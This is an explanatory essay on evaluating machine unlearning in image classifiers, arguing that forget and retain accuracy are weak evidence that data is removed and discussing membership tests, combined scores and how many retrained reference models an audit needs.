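# Why forget and retain accuracy are weak evidence of machine unlearning, and what audits should measure instead

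## What unlearning promises and how it is usually scored

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a chosen part of its data. Research on it goes back more than twenty years, to work on an older kind of classifier. Policy interest dates from about 2016, when technical experts and policymakers began to cite unlearning as a way to comply with the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

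Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand, with some exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often assume that this right covers models trained on the data, but the question is still open, as Bogen and colleagues point out. They also think it would be extreme to erase a whole model because one person asked, since the model will have learned from thousands of other people. Unlearning is proposed as a way to remove one person's contribution and keep the rest without training the model again.

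Many unlearning requests have nothing to do with privacy. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) mentions training examples that are outdated or mislabeled, reflect harmful biases, or were planted by an attacker to corrupt the model. Copyright is another motive. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), an article for musicians on the trade site Hypebot, reports that AI firms claim they can remove music from a model after training, and asks whether they can.

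### What has to go, and what would count as gone

Deleting a photograph from a company's servers is easy, but removing its influence from a model trained on it is hard. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, in response to small batches of examples. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by earlier ones, so whatever the photograph changed early on affects everything that follows. The order of the batches is also random, so two training runs on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives these as reasons why nobody can simply calculate one example's share of the finished weights and subtract it. Dropping the example from the stored dataset and keeping the old model does not help much either, because models tend to memorise training examples (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023,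 *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*).

The *forget set* is the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, and the *test set* contains examples that the developer never used in training. The *original model* is trained on all the training data, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set only, so the forget set cannot have affected it. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used a realistic case, in which a model estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces and some of those people then ask for deletion. Their photographs are the forget set.

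The goal of unlearning is that an observer shown a model can do no better than guess whether it was unlearned or retrained. Because training runs vary, the comparison is between the distribution of models that unlearning might produce and the distribution that retraining might produce. Bourtoule and colleagues require the two distributions to be identical, while looser definitions allow a small difference, quantified by epsilon.

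A developer can make a chatbot refuse to discuss a certain person by filtering its outputs, without changing its weights. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and warn against treating it as interchangeable with removal. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, because models generalise beyond their training examples. A model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman. A model can also appear to have forgotten information that is still recoverable. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study of this problem. Standard tests can suggest that a model has forgotten specific information, but the researchers got different results when they changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

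For an image classifier, the counterpart of refusing to answer is giving a wrong label. Many unlearning methods work by making the model worse on the forget set. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) object that this is not the same as making it behave as if it had never trained on those examples. A model that never trained on a particular clear photograph of a horse will probably still label it a horse, because it learned from photographs of other horses. If an unlearned model labels it a truck, it makes a mistake that a retrained model probably would not, and the odd label can reveal that someone asked for the photograph to be removed. Liu and colleagues call this the Streisand effect. It is the main danger of *over-forgetting*, which means pushing a model further from the forget set than retraining would have.

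The right error rate on the forget set depends on why the data is being removed. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that when the goal is to remove biased labels, the model should make as many errors on the forget set as possible, since it should never repeat those labels. For a privacy request, they argue that the error rate should be only as high as that of a model retrained without the data. An auditor who must establish that the data's influence is gone needs the second standard.

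### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Exact unlearning* produces a model that the forget set has not influenced. Retraining from scratch without the forget set does this, and researchers often call it the gold standard. But retraining takes a lot of compute, particularly if deletion requests keep arriving.

Planning for deletion before training starts can avoid some of the computation that retraining requires. SISA, a scheme from Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each shard, and combines the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. Each example is in only one shard, so a deletion request requires retraining only that shard's model. SISA also feeds in each shard slice by slice and saves the weights before every new slice, so retraining can restart from the weights saved just before the slice containing the deleted example.

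The savings vary a lot. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on the Purchase dataset, a fairly simple task, 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points. Tuning can't help in the case Triantafillou and colleagues describe, where the forget set is spread over every shard, so the developer has to retrain every model and saves nothing.

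*Approximate unlearning* starts from the original model and adjusts it, in the hope of landing close to where retraining would have led. These are the methods that come up most often:

- Fine-tuning continues training for a few passes over the retain set alone, so that the model loses the forget set through neglect.
- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, moving the weights in whichever direction increases the model's error there.
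- Random relabelling assigns random labels to the forget examples and trains the model on those.
- SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set.
- SalUn, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SalUn*, usually applies random relabelling, but changes only the weights to which the model's error on the forget set is most sensitive (by default, half of them).
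- Sparsity-based unlearning, from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, sets many weights to zero before unlearning, or fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

SCRUB has a variant for privacy requests, because the basic method can drive error on the forget set suspiciously high. The variant saves the model after every pass. After the last pass, it measures the final model's error on held-out examples similar to the forget set, then goes back to the saved version whose forget-set error is closest to that figure.

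All of these methods are fast. For deep networks, though, none of them comes with a proof of how close the result is to a retrained model, so the evidence has to come from measurement.

### The usual results table

Image classification is the most studied setting, and CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark for it. The dataset has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, bird, horse and truck. Researchers pose the problem in two ways. In *random forgetting*, the forget set is a random sample from all ten classes, often a tenth of the training images. In *class-wise forgetting*, it is every training image of one class, such as airplanes. Both versions can remove the same number of images, but the model should behave very differently afterwards. After random forgetting, it should still recognise airplanes, including most of those in the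 forget set. If the whole airplane class is removed, a retrained model has no training examples with the label "airplane" and will not use it.

Besides accuracy, the results usually include a score for *membership inference*, the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Models often respond differently to examples they trained on, for instance with more confidence. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that outputs alone can be enough to infer membership. On models they built with Google's commercial training service from 10,000 retail records each, their test had a median accuracy of 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. With Amazon's service it was 74%. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, knowing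 that someone's record was in the data reveals the diagnosis. An auditor can run the same test on an unlearned model, where it should identify forget-set examples as training data no more often than examples the model never trained on. A test with *black-box* access uses only outputs, while *white-box* access adds the weights and internal features. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, say that white-box tests generally put an upper bound on what leaks, though Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the extra access did not always produce a better attack.

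The figures below come from experiments by Fan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network. The experiments did not include SCRUB. Their paper reports "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus forget accuracy, so the forget column here is 100% minus their figure.

| Forgetting | Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Membership score (%) | Minutes |
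|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% | Retrained | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 43.29 |
| | Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 2.37 |
| | Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| | Random relabelling | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 2.64 |
| | Sparsity-based | 95.81 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 9.84 | 2.36 |
| | SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 2.66 |
| Class-wise | Retrained | 0.00 | 100.00 | 92.47 | 100.00 | 41.93 |
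| | Fine-tuning | 68.31 | 99.92 | 94.78 | 93.53 | 2.28 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 38.92 | 38.18 | 99.98 | 0.13 |
| | Random relabelling | 10.67 | 99.92 | 94.52 | 100.00 | 2.45 |
| | Sparsity-based | 0.00 | 97.92 | 92.29 | 100.00 | 2.29 |
| | SalUn | 0.09 | 99.93 | 94.56 | 100.00 | 2.46 |

Papers offer forget accuracy as evidence of forgetting, but they interpret it differently. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), whose experiments remove whole classes, expects an effective method to reduce it substantially. That makes sense when the retrained model scores zero. Under random forgetting, however, the retrained model gets almost 95% of the forget set right, about the same as on the test set, so a method that drove forget accuracy to zero would have failed badly. Jia and colleagues therefore say that lower forget accuracy is not necessarily better and that it should be close to the retrained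 model's. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses this comparison as its main measure, the *accuracy gap*, which is the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. In the random-forgetting rows, the gap is 4.61 points for fine-tuning, 2.39 for SalUn and 1.06 for the sparsity-based method.

Retain accuracy is meant to show whether unlearning has damaged what the model learned from the data it may keep, and test accuracy whether it has damaged performance on new images. (For class-wise forgetting, Jia and colleagues leave the forgotten class out of the test set.) In the class-wise rows, gradient ascent brings forget accuracy down to 0.09%, almost exactly right, but leaves accuracy on everything else below 40%, which forget accuracy alone would not reveal. The sparsity-based method does milder damage. Under random forgetting, it has the smallest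 accuracy gap of the five methods but loses more than two points on both the retain and test sets, which Fan and colleagues use as a warning against judging by a single metric.

The membership score in this table is the percentage of the forget set that a simple test, based on the model's confidence, classifies as absent from the training data. Authors take a higher score to mean that less information about the forget set remains. The retrained model's score conflicts with that reading, because the model never trained on any of these images, yet under random forgetting the test classifies only 12.88% of them as unseen. Random relabelling scores higher, at 37.36%, but is the furthest from retraining of the methods shown.

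Other papers use a different scale, on which 50% means that the test cannot separate forgotten examples from unseen ones. Mirlach and colleagues applied a stronger test to the same kind of network, with a random tenth of the data to be forgotten, and report 59.50% for the original model and 50.19% for the retrained one. However, *Learning with Unlearning* cautions that scores near 50% do not by themselves prove successful unlearning.

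The last column gives running time, which is the reason to use approximate unlearning. Retraining took over 40 minutes, while every other method shown took less than three. The difference hardly matters for a small network, but the same ratio on a large model could determine whether a company honours a deletion request at all.

Fan and colleagues then rank the methods by averaging their four distances from the retrained model (forget, retain and test accuracy, plus membership score). SalUn has the lowest average under random forgetting, at 1.15 points, compared with 3.78 for fine-tuning. The average is convenient for ranking, but it weights all four distances equally, so a method can offset a poor result on the forget set by closely matching the retrained model on the retain and test data.

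## Why accuracy figures cannot show that data is gone

If unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model would be as accurate as the retrained model on every set of examples, apart from variation between training runs. But matching accuracies don't prove that the data's influence is gone, although authors often treat them as proof. Two models can get the same share of a set right and still differ in which examples they get right and how confident they are. Many papers also compare the unlearned model's accuracy with the wrong number.

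### The wrong target for forget accuracy

Random-guessing accuracy is usually far below a model's accuracy on unseen data, but Tsiolakis and colleagues treat the two as one target. They write that successful unlearning should minimise forget accuracy, ideally to the level of a model that never trained on the data, "no better than random guessing or its baseline generalization performance on unseen data". *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) also treats lower forget accuracy as better forgetting. On CIFAR-10, one of the datasets Tsiolakis and colleagues use, random guessing gets about 10% right, while Fan and colleagues' retrained network got almost 95% of a random forget set right. A model retrained in Tsiolakis and colleagues' setup would score lower, because they removed a fifth of the training examples and deliberately overfitted their models, but it should still do about as well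 on the removed images as on any others it has not seen.

Suppose the forget set is 1,000 random images and the retrained model gets 948 of them right. A method that reaches chance level has over-forgotten, because it gets about 100 right and so mislabels at least 848 images that the retrained model labels correctly.

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) built three CIFAR-10 forget sets of 3,000 images each, which differed in how strongly a model memorises the images. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model trained on all the data labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without that image does. A model can label low-scoring images correctly by learning from other images, but it mostly gets high-scoring images right only if it trained on them. The original model labelled every image in all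 three sets correctly.

| Forget set | Retrained model, forget accuracy (%) | Retrained model, test accuracy (%) | SalUn, forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.7 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
| Medium | 73.6 | 83.0 | 51.1 |
| Hard | 23.4 | 83.0 | 32.3 |

SalUn made the images in the easy set stand out. When Zhao and colleagues ran a simple membership test, it classified 96% of these images as unseen on the SalUn model, but only 1% on the retrained model. A ranking that treats lower forget accuracy as better would still place SalUn above retraining on this set.

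The same problem arises with models that answer questions about images. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), the retrained model answered 77–85% of the forget-set questions correctly, because it could infer some of the answers from the retained data. Pushing an unlearned model's accuracy below that level makes it less like the retrained model.

In class-wise forgetting, forget accuracy should be 0%, but reaching that target is weak evidence that the data is gone. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) reports that a trivially fine-tuned model reached 0% forget accuracy on all three datasets tested, and beat the retrained model on a membership test, without any real unlearning. Editing only the last layer so that the network never outputs "airplane" would also reduce accuracy on that class to 0%.

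### Why test accuracy is a poor substitute

Developers use unlearning to avoid retraining, so they may have no retrained model to compare with. Test accuracy seems a reasonable substitute for a retrained model's forget accuracy, since that model has trained on neither the test set nor the forget set. The substitute works fairly well when the forget set is random. In Fan and colleagues' results, the two accuracies were almost the same.

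Using test accuracy as the target for forget accuracy fails when the forget set is easier or harder than the test set. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the retrained model's test accuracy hardly changed from one forget set to another, but its forget accuracy fell from 99.7% on the easy set to 23.4% on the hard set. A model that met the target on the easy set would make about 460 more mistakes there than the retrained model. On the hard set, it would still label almost 1,800 more images correctly than the retrained model did. The mismatch was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the retrained model got 2.6% of the hard forget set right and 73.6% of the test set.

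The people who ask for deletion may not be a random sample. In the face-photograph task that Triantafillou and colleagues used for their competition, the original model had a test accuracy of 96.4%, but a retrained model got only 85.6% of the forget set right. This may be partly because the organisers kept all of a person's photographs on the same side of the split, so the retrained model had never trained on the faces in the forget set.

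SCRUB's privacy variant takes its target from held-out examples that resemble the forget set, such as those of the same class. This is better than using the whole test set, but matching by class corrects only for an unusual mix of classes. If the forget set were made up of unusual photographs within each class, the target would still be wrong.

### How equal averages hide different models

Even with the right target, a match can be misleading. Suppose the forget set has 1,000 examples, and the retrained and unlearned models each get 856 right. The accuracy gap is zero. But each model is right on 90 examples that the other gets wrong:

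| | Retrained model right | Retrained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlearned model right** | 766 | 90 |
| **Unlearned model wrong** | 90 | 54 |

Only one of the two models is right on 180 examples, or 18% of the forget set. The unlearned model is the one that is right on 90 of them, which is the more worrying half because it may still remember those examples. It gets the other 90 wrong, which may be a result of over-forgetting. Because the two groups are the same size, they cancel in the average, and both models have the same accuracy on the forget set.

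Some of the 180 may not result from bad unlearning, because two models retrained with different random seeds will also disagree on some examples. Only disagreement beyond that level counts against the unlearned model.

SalUn's results suggest how errors could cancel. Its forget accuracy was 18.4 points below the retrained model's on the easy set and 8.9 points above it on the hard set. If it behaved the same way on a mixed forget set with two hard images for every easy one, the accuracy gap would be only about 0.2 points.

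Because an average can hide differences on individual examples, Zhao and colleagues also counted the examples on which the unlearned and retrained models made different predictions. They report disagreement of roughly 7–15% even for the hard forget set, which they describe as low and take as support for scoring by accuracy. These percentages must include many examples outside the forget set, which dilute the disagreement on the ones that matter. The original model got all of the hard images right and the retrained model got 23.4% right, so they must have disagreed on at least 76.6% of those images, but the reported figure for that pair is 7.3%.

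Averages are also a poor measure of privacy. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024) argues that people without a strict guarantee of privacy will care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves. It makes this argument against papers that report only the average success of a membership test, but the argument applies equally to forget accuracy. If a model has forgotten 999 people's data but clearly retains one person's, a good average does not protect that person.

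### How accuracy discards confidence

Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks highest. Suppose a retrained model gives "horse" a probability of 55% for a forgotten photograph of a horse, and the unlearned model gives it 99%. Both answers count as correct, but in many membership tests the extra confidence is evidence that the photograph was in the training data.

Mirlach and colleagues compared several methods for unlearning a random 1% of the training data in Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. One method, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate a deliberately bad model on the forget set. The membership score below is the chance that their test ranks a random forgotten image as more likely to be training data than a random unseen image, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

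| Model | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Membership score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.99 | 99.96 | 61.24 | 87.77 |
| Retrained | 99.99 | 61.48 | 60.89 | 49.79 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.11 | 63.70 | 52.31 | 62.48 |
| Bad Teacher | 99.99 | 63.70 | 60.62 | 24.98 |

Fine-tuning and Bad Teacher produce models with the same forget accuracy, 2.22 points from the retrained model's. In the membership test, however, the fine-tuned model still responds to the forgotten images somewhat as it does to training data, while the Bad Teacher model is less confident on them than it would be on images it had never seen. A membership test score of 25% isn't safer than 50%, because an attacker who reverses the test's answers is right 75% of the time.

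Some papers report a measure that uses the models' output probabilities. *Learning with Unlearning*, for instance, calculates how much the unlearned and retrained models' output distributions differ (their KL divergence). This measure would distinguish a probability of 55% from one of 99%.

An unlearned model can also move closer to the retrained model in accuracy while its internal activations move further away. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* examined 170 unlearned models whose general performance had not collapsed. Of these, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in forget and retain accuracy, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations, so at least 121 had done both. Changing the order of the answer options also revealed remaining knowledge despite low forget accuracy.

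### When a method aims at the figure it reports

Kurmanji and colleagues stop training SCRUB once forget-set error has risen without raising retain-set error, and the privacy variant then picks a saved version of the model by its forget-set error. Both rules use the same figures that papers later report as evidence of success.

A method that only damages the model might lower forget accuracy by two points on every pass, from 99% to 75%. If the target is 85.6%, the developer can choose the version saved after seven passes, which has a forget accuracy of 85%, and report a gap of 0.6 points even though the method has not removed any specific data.

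Choosing a version this way is legitimate, and Kurmanji and colleagues found that reverting to an earlier version made SCRUB much more resistant to membership tests. But once a developer has used a figure to choose the model, a good value of that figure is weak evidence that the model has forgotten. The same is true of membership scores. Grimes and colleagues ran 100 trials for each method to find settings that brought a membership test's accuracy close to 50% while keeping validation accuracy high. If they had then presented the same test's score as proof of privacy, readers would have learned little more than that the search had worked.

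As a precaution, the competition organisers did not reveal which tests produced the scores on the public leaderboard. They also rescored every entry for the final ranking, using a new random split into forget and retain sets. An auditor can do something similar by asking which figures the developer used to choose settings, and then testing with different ones.

### Retain and test accuracy measure usefulness

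The original model can have excellent retain and test accuracy even though it has forgotten nothing. With Zhao and colleagues' hard forget set, it scored 100% on the retain set, the same as the retrained model, and 84.4% on the test set, slightly above the retrained model's 83.0%.

Both mismatches occurred in the competition. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, SCRUB kept high retain and test accuracy but had a low forgetting score. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights in the network's main layers before fine-tuning it, and received the largest penalty for lost accuracy. A reader who saw only retain and test accuracy would have preferred SCRUB.

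### The competition's test of the accuracy gap

Triantafillou and colleagues compared the accuracy gap with their own forgetting score on several established methods and leading entries to the 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The score is higher when a test is less able to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones by their outputs on each forgotten example.

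The retrained model got 85.6% of the forget set right and plain fine-tuning got 93.6%, a gap of 8.0 points. Fine-tuning also had the lowest forgetting score. The paper describes fine-tuning as poor on both measures but says it has the "lowest" gap, which would make it the best method on that measure. "Lowest" is probably a slip for "worst", since the same sentence attributes the poor result to fine-tuning's excessive forget accuracy.

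Under that interpretation, the two measures are consistent for fine-tuning, but they often conflict for the other methods. Several of those methods had similar accuracy gaps but very different forgetting scores. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap is not a good proxy for unlearning as they define it.

This comparison used one dataset and one network design, and the forgetting score depends on which tests the organisers chose. They do not claim that it suits every use of unlearning. Still, when the measures disagree, there is good reason to trust a low forgetting score over a small accuracy gap. If a test can reliably tell unlearned from retrained models by their outputs on a forgotten example, the models differ even if their average accuracy matches. The forgetting score is also calculated separately for each example and uses the model's confidence, so it can detect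 differences that accuracy misses.

### Combined scores

Because no single figure covers both forgetting and usefulness, many papers combine several. The *average gap* is the mean distance from the retrained model that Fan and colleagues used for their ranking. With F, R and T for forget, retain and test accuracy, M for a membership score, and the subscripts u and r for the unlearned and retrained models, it is:

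average gap = (|F_u − F_r| + |R_u − R_r| + |T_u − T_r| + |M_u − M_r|) / 4

Papers such as *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) use all four terms, while Triantafillou and colleagues describe a version with only the three accuracies. The choice between these versions matters a lot.

For Bad Teacher on Tiny-ImageNet, the gaps are 2.22 points for forget accuracy, 0.00 for retain accuracy, 0.27 for test accuracy and 24.81 for the membership score. They average 6.83, close to fine-tuning's 6.60, so the two methods look about equally good. But most of Bad Teacher's average gap comes from marking the forgotten data, while fine-tuning loses points both for remembering that data and for lower test accuracy. Without the membership score, Bad Teacher's average gap would be 0.83, and the method would look almost perfect.

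The accuracy-only version can give the original model, which has unlearned nothing, a better score than models that have been through unlearning. When Mirlach and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the original model's three accuracies differed from the retrained model's by an average of 2.07 points, calculated from the mean accuracies in their results. That is a smaller gap than six of the ten unlearning methods had, including fine-tuning at 2.49 and their own method at 2.40. The original model's forget accuracy is 100%, compared with 94.28% for the retrained model, but its average gap stays small because unlearning hasn't lowered its accuracy on the other two sets. With the membership term included, its average gap is 3.88, and none of the ten methods has a larger one.

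The *tug-of-war* score, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, multiplies instead of averaging. Accuracies are written as proportions, and 1 is a perfect match:

tug-of-war = (1 − |F_u − F_r|) × (1 − |R_u − R_r|) × (1 − |T_u − T_r|)

For SalUn on the easy forget set, the differences are 0.184 for forget accuracy, almost zero for retain accuracy and 0.051 for test accuracy. The score is therefore about 0.816 × 1.000 × 0.949 = 0.774.

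Multiplying the accuracy comparisons makes it harder to hide a serious failure on one of them. On the hard forget set, the original model closely matches the retrained model on the retain and test sets, but its tug-of-war score is only 0.231 because its forget accuracy is far from the retrained model's. On the easy set, the original model scores 0.988 without any unlearning, equal to the best unlearning method. Zhao and colleagues suggest that doing nothing might be acceptable there, since a retrained model would make almost the same predictions. That is reasonable if only predictions matter, but in a privacy audit, a high score on easy examples is little evidence that a method can remove anything.

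Both combined scores compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, so they avoid the mistake of using chance-level or test accuracy as the target. But errors on different examples can still cancel out in their accuracy terms, which also don't measure confidence. Developers can tune a method to either score. Both scores also mix usefulness with forgetting, so the total alone doesn't show which one a method did well on.

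A membership score helps with confidence, but only to the extent that the membership test is reliable. Zhao and colleagues also calculated a version of tug-of-war that replaces forget accuracy with the share of the forget set that a simple membership test classifies as unseen. On the easy set, this change lowered SalUn's score from 0.774 to 0.054.

### What accuracy is still good for

Measuring accuracy takes little compute because it needs only one pass through a set of labelled examples. Measuring the accuracy gap also requires a retrained model, but nothing more. By contrast, the competition organisers used 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones to score each entry. A developer who wants to discard bad settings quickly therefore has good reason to check accuracy first.

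Accuracy is also the right way to measure whether a classifier still does its job. This is particularly important when deletion requests keep arriving, because small losses can add up. Grimes and colleagues repeatedly removed 1% of CIFAR-10's training data from the same model and measured test accuracy after every round. Bad Teacher quickly reduced the model to random guessing, while other methods maintained or even improved its accuracy. Testing after only one request might not have revealed this difference.

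For some purposes, such as removing biased labels, forget accuracy directly measures whether unlearning has achieved its goal. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that simple proxies such as the accuracy gap may be enough for some uses.

In a privacy audit, the gap in forget accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models is most useful when it is large, because models indistinguishable from retrained ones would have the same forget accuracy on average. A large, consistent gap is therefore strong evidence that unlearning failed. On the hard forget set, the original model scores 100% and the retrained model scores 23.4%, which is enough to reject the original model without a membership test.

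How large a gap must be to be meaningful depends on how much retrained models differ from one another. Zhao and colleagues trained three such models for the hard set, and the 95% confidence interval around the models' average forget accuracy was 5.8 points either way. A five-point gap there could be due to chance variation between training runs, and an auditor with only one retrained model could not tell whether it was.

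## Training the reference models and choosing what to forget

An auditor needs several retrained models to measure the variation between training runs, and training them accounts for most of the cost of an audit. The result depends on which examples the auditor picks as the forget set, since a method that succeeds on one set can fail badly on another.

### Building a reference

A good reference model differs from the original only in that its training data did not include the forget set. The architecture, the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the rest of the training recipe stay the same. The competition organisers, for example, used ResNet-18 for both their original and retrained models. If they had given the retrained models a better learning rate, that would have caused some of the difference between the retrained and unlearned models.

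Some training settings are calculated from the training data, so leaving out the forget set can take more than deleting files. The organisers gave rare age groups more weight in training, based on how often each group occurred. All the forgotten photographs came from two of the ten age groups, so weights calculated before the deletion would carry a slight trace of those photographs into the reference. An auditor should recalculate such settings from the retain set. Settings that the developer chose by trial and error on the full data could also carry a trace. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, recommend using the same ones for the reference anyway, and the trace is probably negligible for a small forget set.

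Overlap between the forget and retain sets is a bigger danger. If half of a person's photographs stay in the retain set, the retrained model learns the face from those, and an unlearned model that still recognises the face will seem successful by comparison. This is a good reason to put all of a person's photographs on one side of the split, as the organisers did, and to search the retain set for near-duplicates before training.

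Each reference then gets its own random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the batches.

### How much retrained models differ

Average accuracy often varies little from one retrained model to the next. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times, leaving out a random tenth of the images each time. Forget accuracy averaged 94.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. Accuracy can vary much more when the forget set is unusual, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' hard set.

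Retrained models can differ more on individual examples than on averages. One might give a forgotten photograph's correct label a probability of 55%, and another might give it 90%. An auditor who has trained only the first will find an unlearned model's 90% suspicious, although it is within the normal range. Estimating that range for every forgotten example takes many models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to generative models, using the difference produced by training randomness alone as its baseline.

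The unlearned models need several seeds too, because each one depends on the original model it started from. Researchers commonly train one original model and run an unlearning method on it three, five or ten times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, tested this practice by training 75 original models for each of their image-classification tasks and running each method ten times on every one. If an auditor trains I original models and unlearns each of them J times, the variance of the average result is:

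variance = (1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

Here σ²_train is the variance from training the original model, and σ²_unlearn is the variance from the unlearning run. Increasing J shrinks only the second term.

For Bad Teacher's forget accuracy after class-wise forgetting, Lanyon and colleagues estimated that the variance averaged 2.21 between original models and 1.66 between unlearning runs from the same model. The mean of ten unlearning runs from one original model would therefore have a standard deviation of 1.54 points, and even unlimited runs could not bring it below 1.49. Using ten original models with one run each would reduce it to 0.62.

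Training usually costs much more than unlearning, so it can still make sense to unlearn each original model a few times. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per original model is roughly:

J = √((σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning))

If training takes 20 times as much compute as unlearning, this comes to about four runs for Bad Teacher. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs an average of 45 original models to get a 95% confidence interval one point wide for Bad Teacher's forget accuracy. Random relabelling needs only one, while UNSIR, another unlearning method, needs 736. Because the number varies so much between methods, an auditor should estimate the variances in a small pilot before deciding how many models to train. These figures are for average accuracy, and comparing models example by example can take more.

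### Why distance between weights misleads

Some researchers have measured how far the unlearned model's weights are from a retrained model's. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, give several reasons not to. Two networks can have very different weights and still calculate the same function. For example, a tiny network might have two internal units, one with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the other with −1 and 5. Swapping the units doesn't change the output, because the network just adds up their contributions. But all four weights change, and the distance between the two versions is √(4² + 4² + 3² + 3²), or about 7.1.

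Different seeds also lead to different weights, so even two good references can be far apart, and nobody knows how small a distance would count as success. Comparing the distributions of weights over many runs would account for the randomness, but it requires many models. Most evaluators who can train that many compare outputs instead, which are easier to interpret.

### What the references cost

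Triantafillou and colleagues calculate their forgetting score from N unlearned and N retrained models, and repeat the calculation E times to get a confidence interval. They describe three sampling schemes, which differ in how much each repeat reuses:

- Full trains N new original models and N new retrained models for every repeat, and reuses nothing.
- Reuse-N-N trains N original and N retrained models once. Each repeat reruns only the unlearning.
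- Reuse-N-1 trains N retrained models but only one original model, which is the starting point for every unlearning run.

They also tried bootstrapping, which trains a pool of models once and draws N at random from it for each repeat, so that the same model can come up more than once. With N = 1,024 and E = 20, as in their comparison of the schemes, the numbers are:

| Scheme | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
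|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping, pool of 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

Retraining one small network took about 43 minutes in the SalUn experiments. At that speed, training the models one after another would take over three years for Full, two months for Reuse-N-N and one month for Reuse-N-1. These figures exclude the unlearning runs. The competition allowed a method to take up to about a fifth of the retraining time, and at that limit 20,480 unlearning runs take as long as 4,096 trainings. With those runs included, Reuse-N-1 saves only about 17% of the total time compared with Reuse-N-N. If the unlearning runs aren't repeated, it saves almost half.

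Full, Reuse-N-N and bootstrapping gave similar forgetting scores and ranked the methods in the same order. Reuse-N-1 differed because it underestimated team fanchuan's entry. That entry adds no random noise, so Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that its runs from a single original model may not cover the whole range of retrained models, especially if that original model is an unlucky one. Lanyon and colleagues' formula is consistent with this, since more unlearning runs cannot average out the randomness of a single training run. The competition used Reuse-N-1, with N = 512 and no repeats, so its leaderboard may have undervalued fanchuan's entry.

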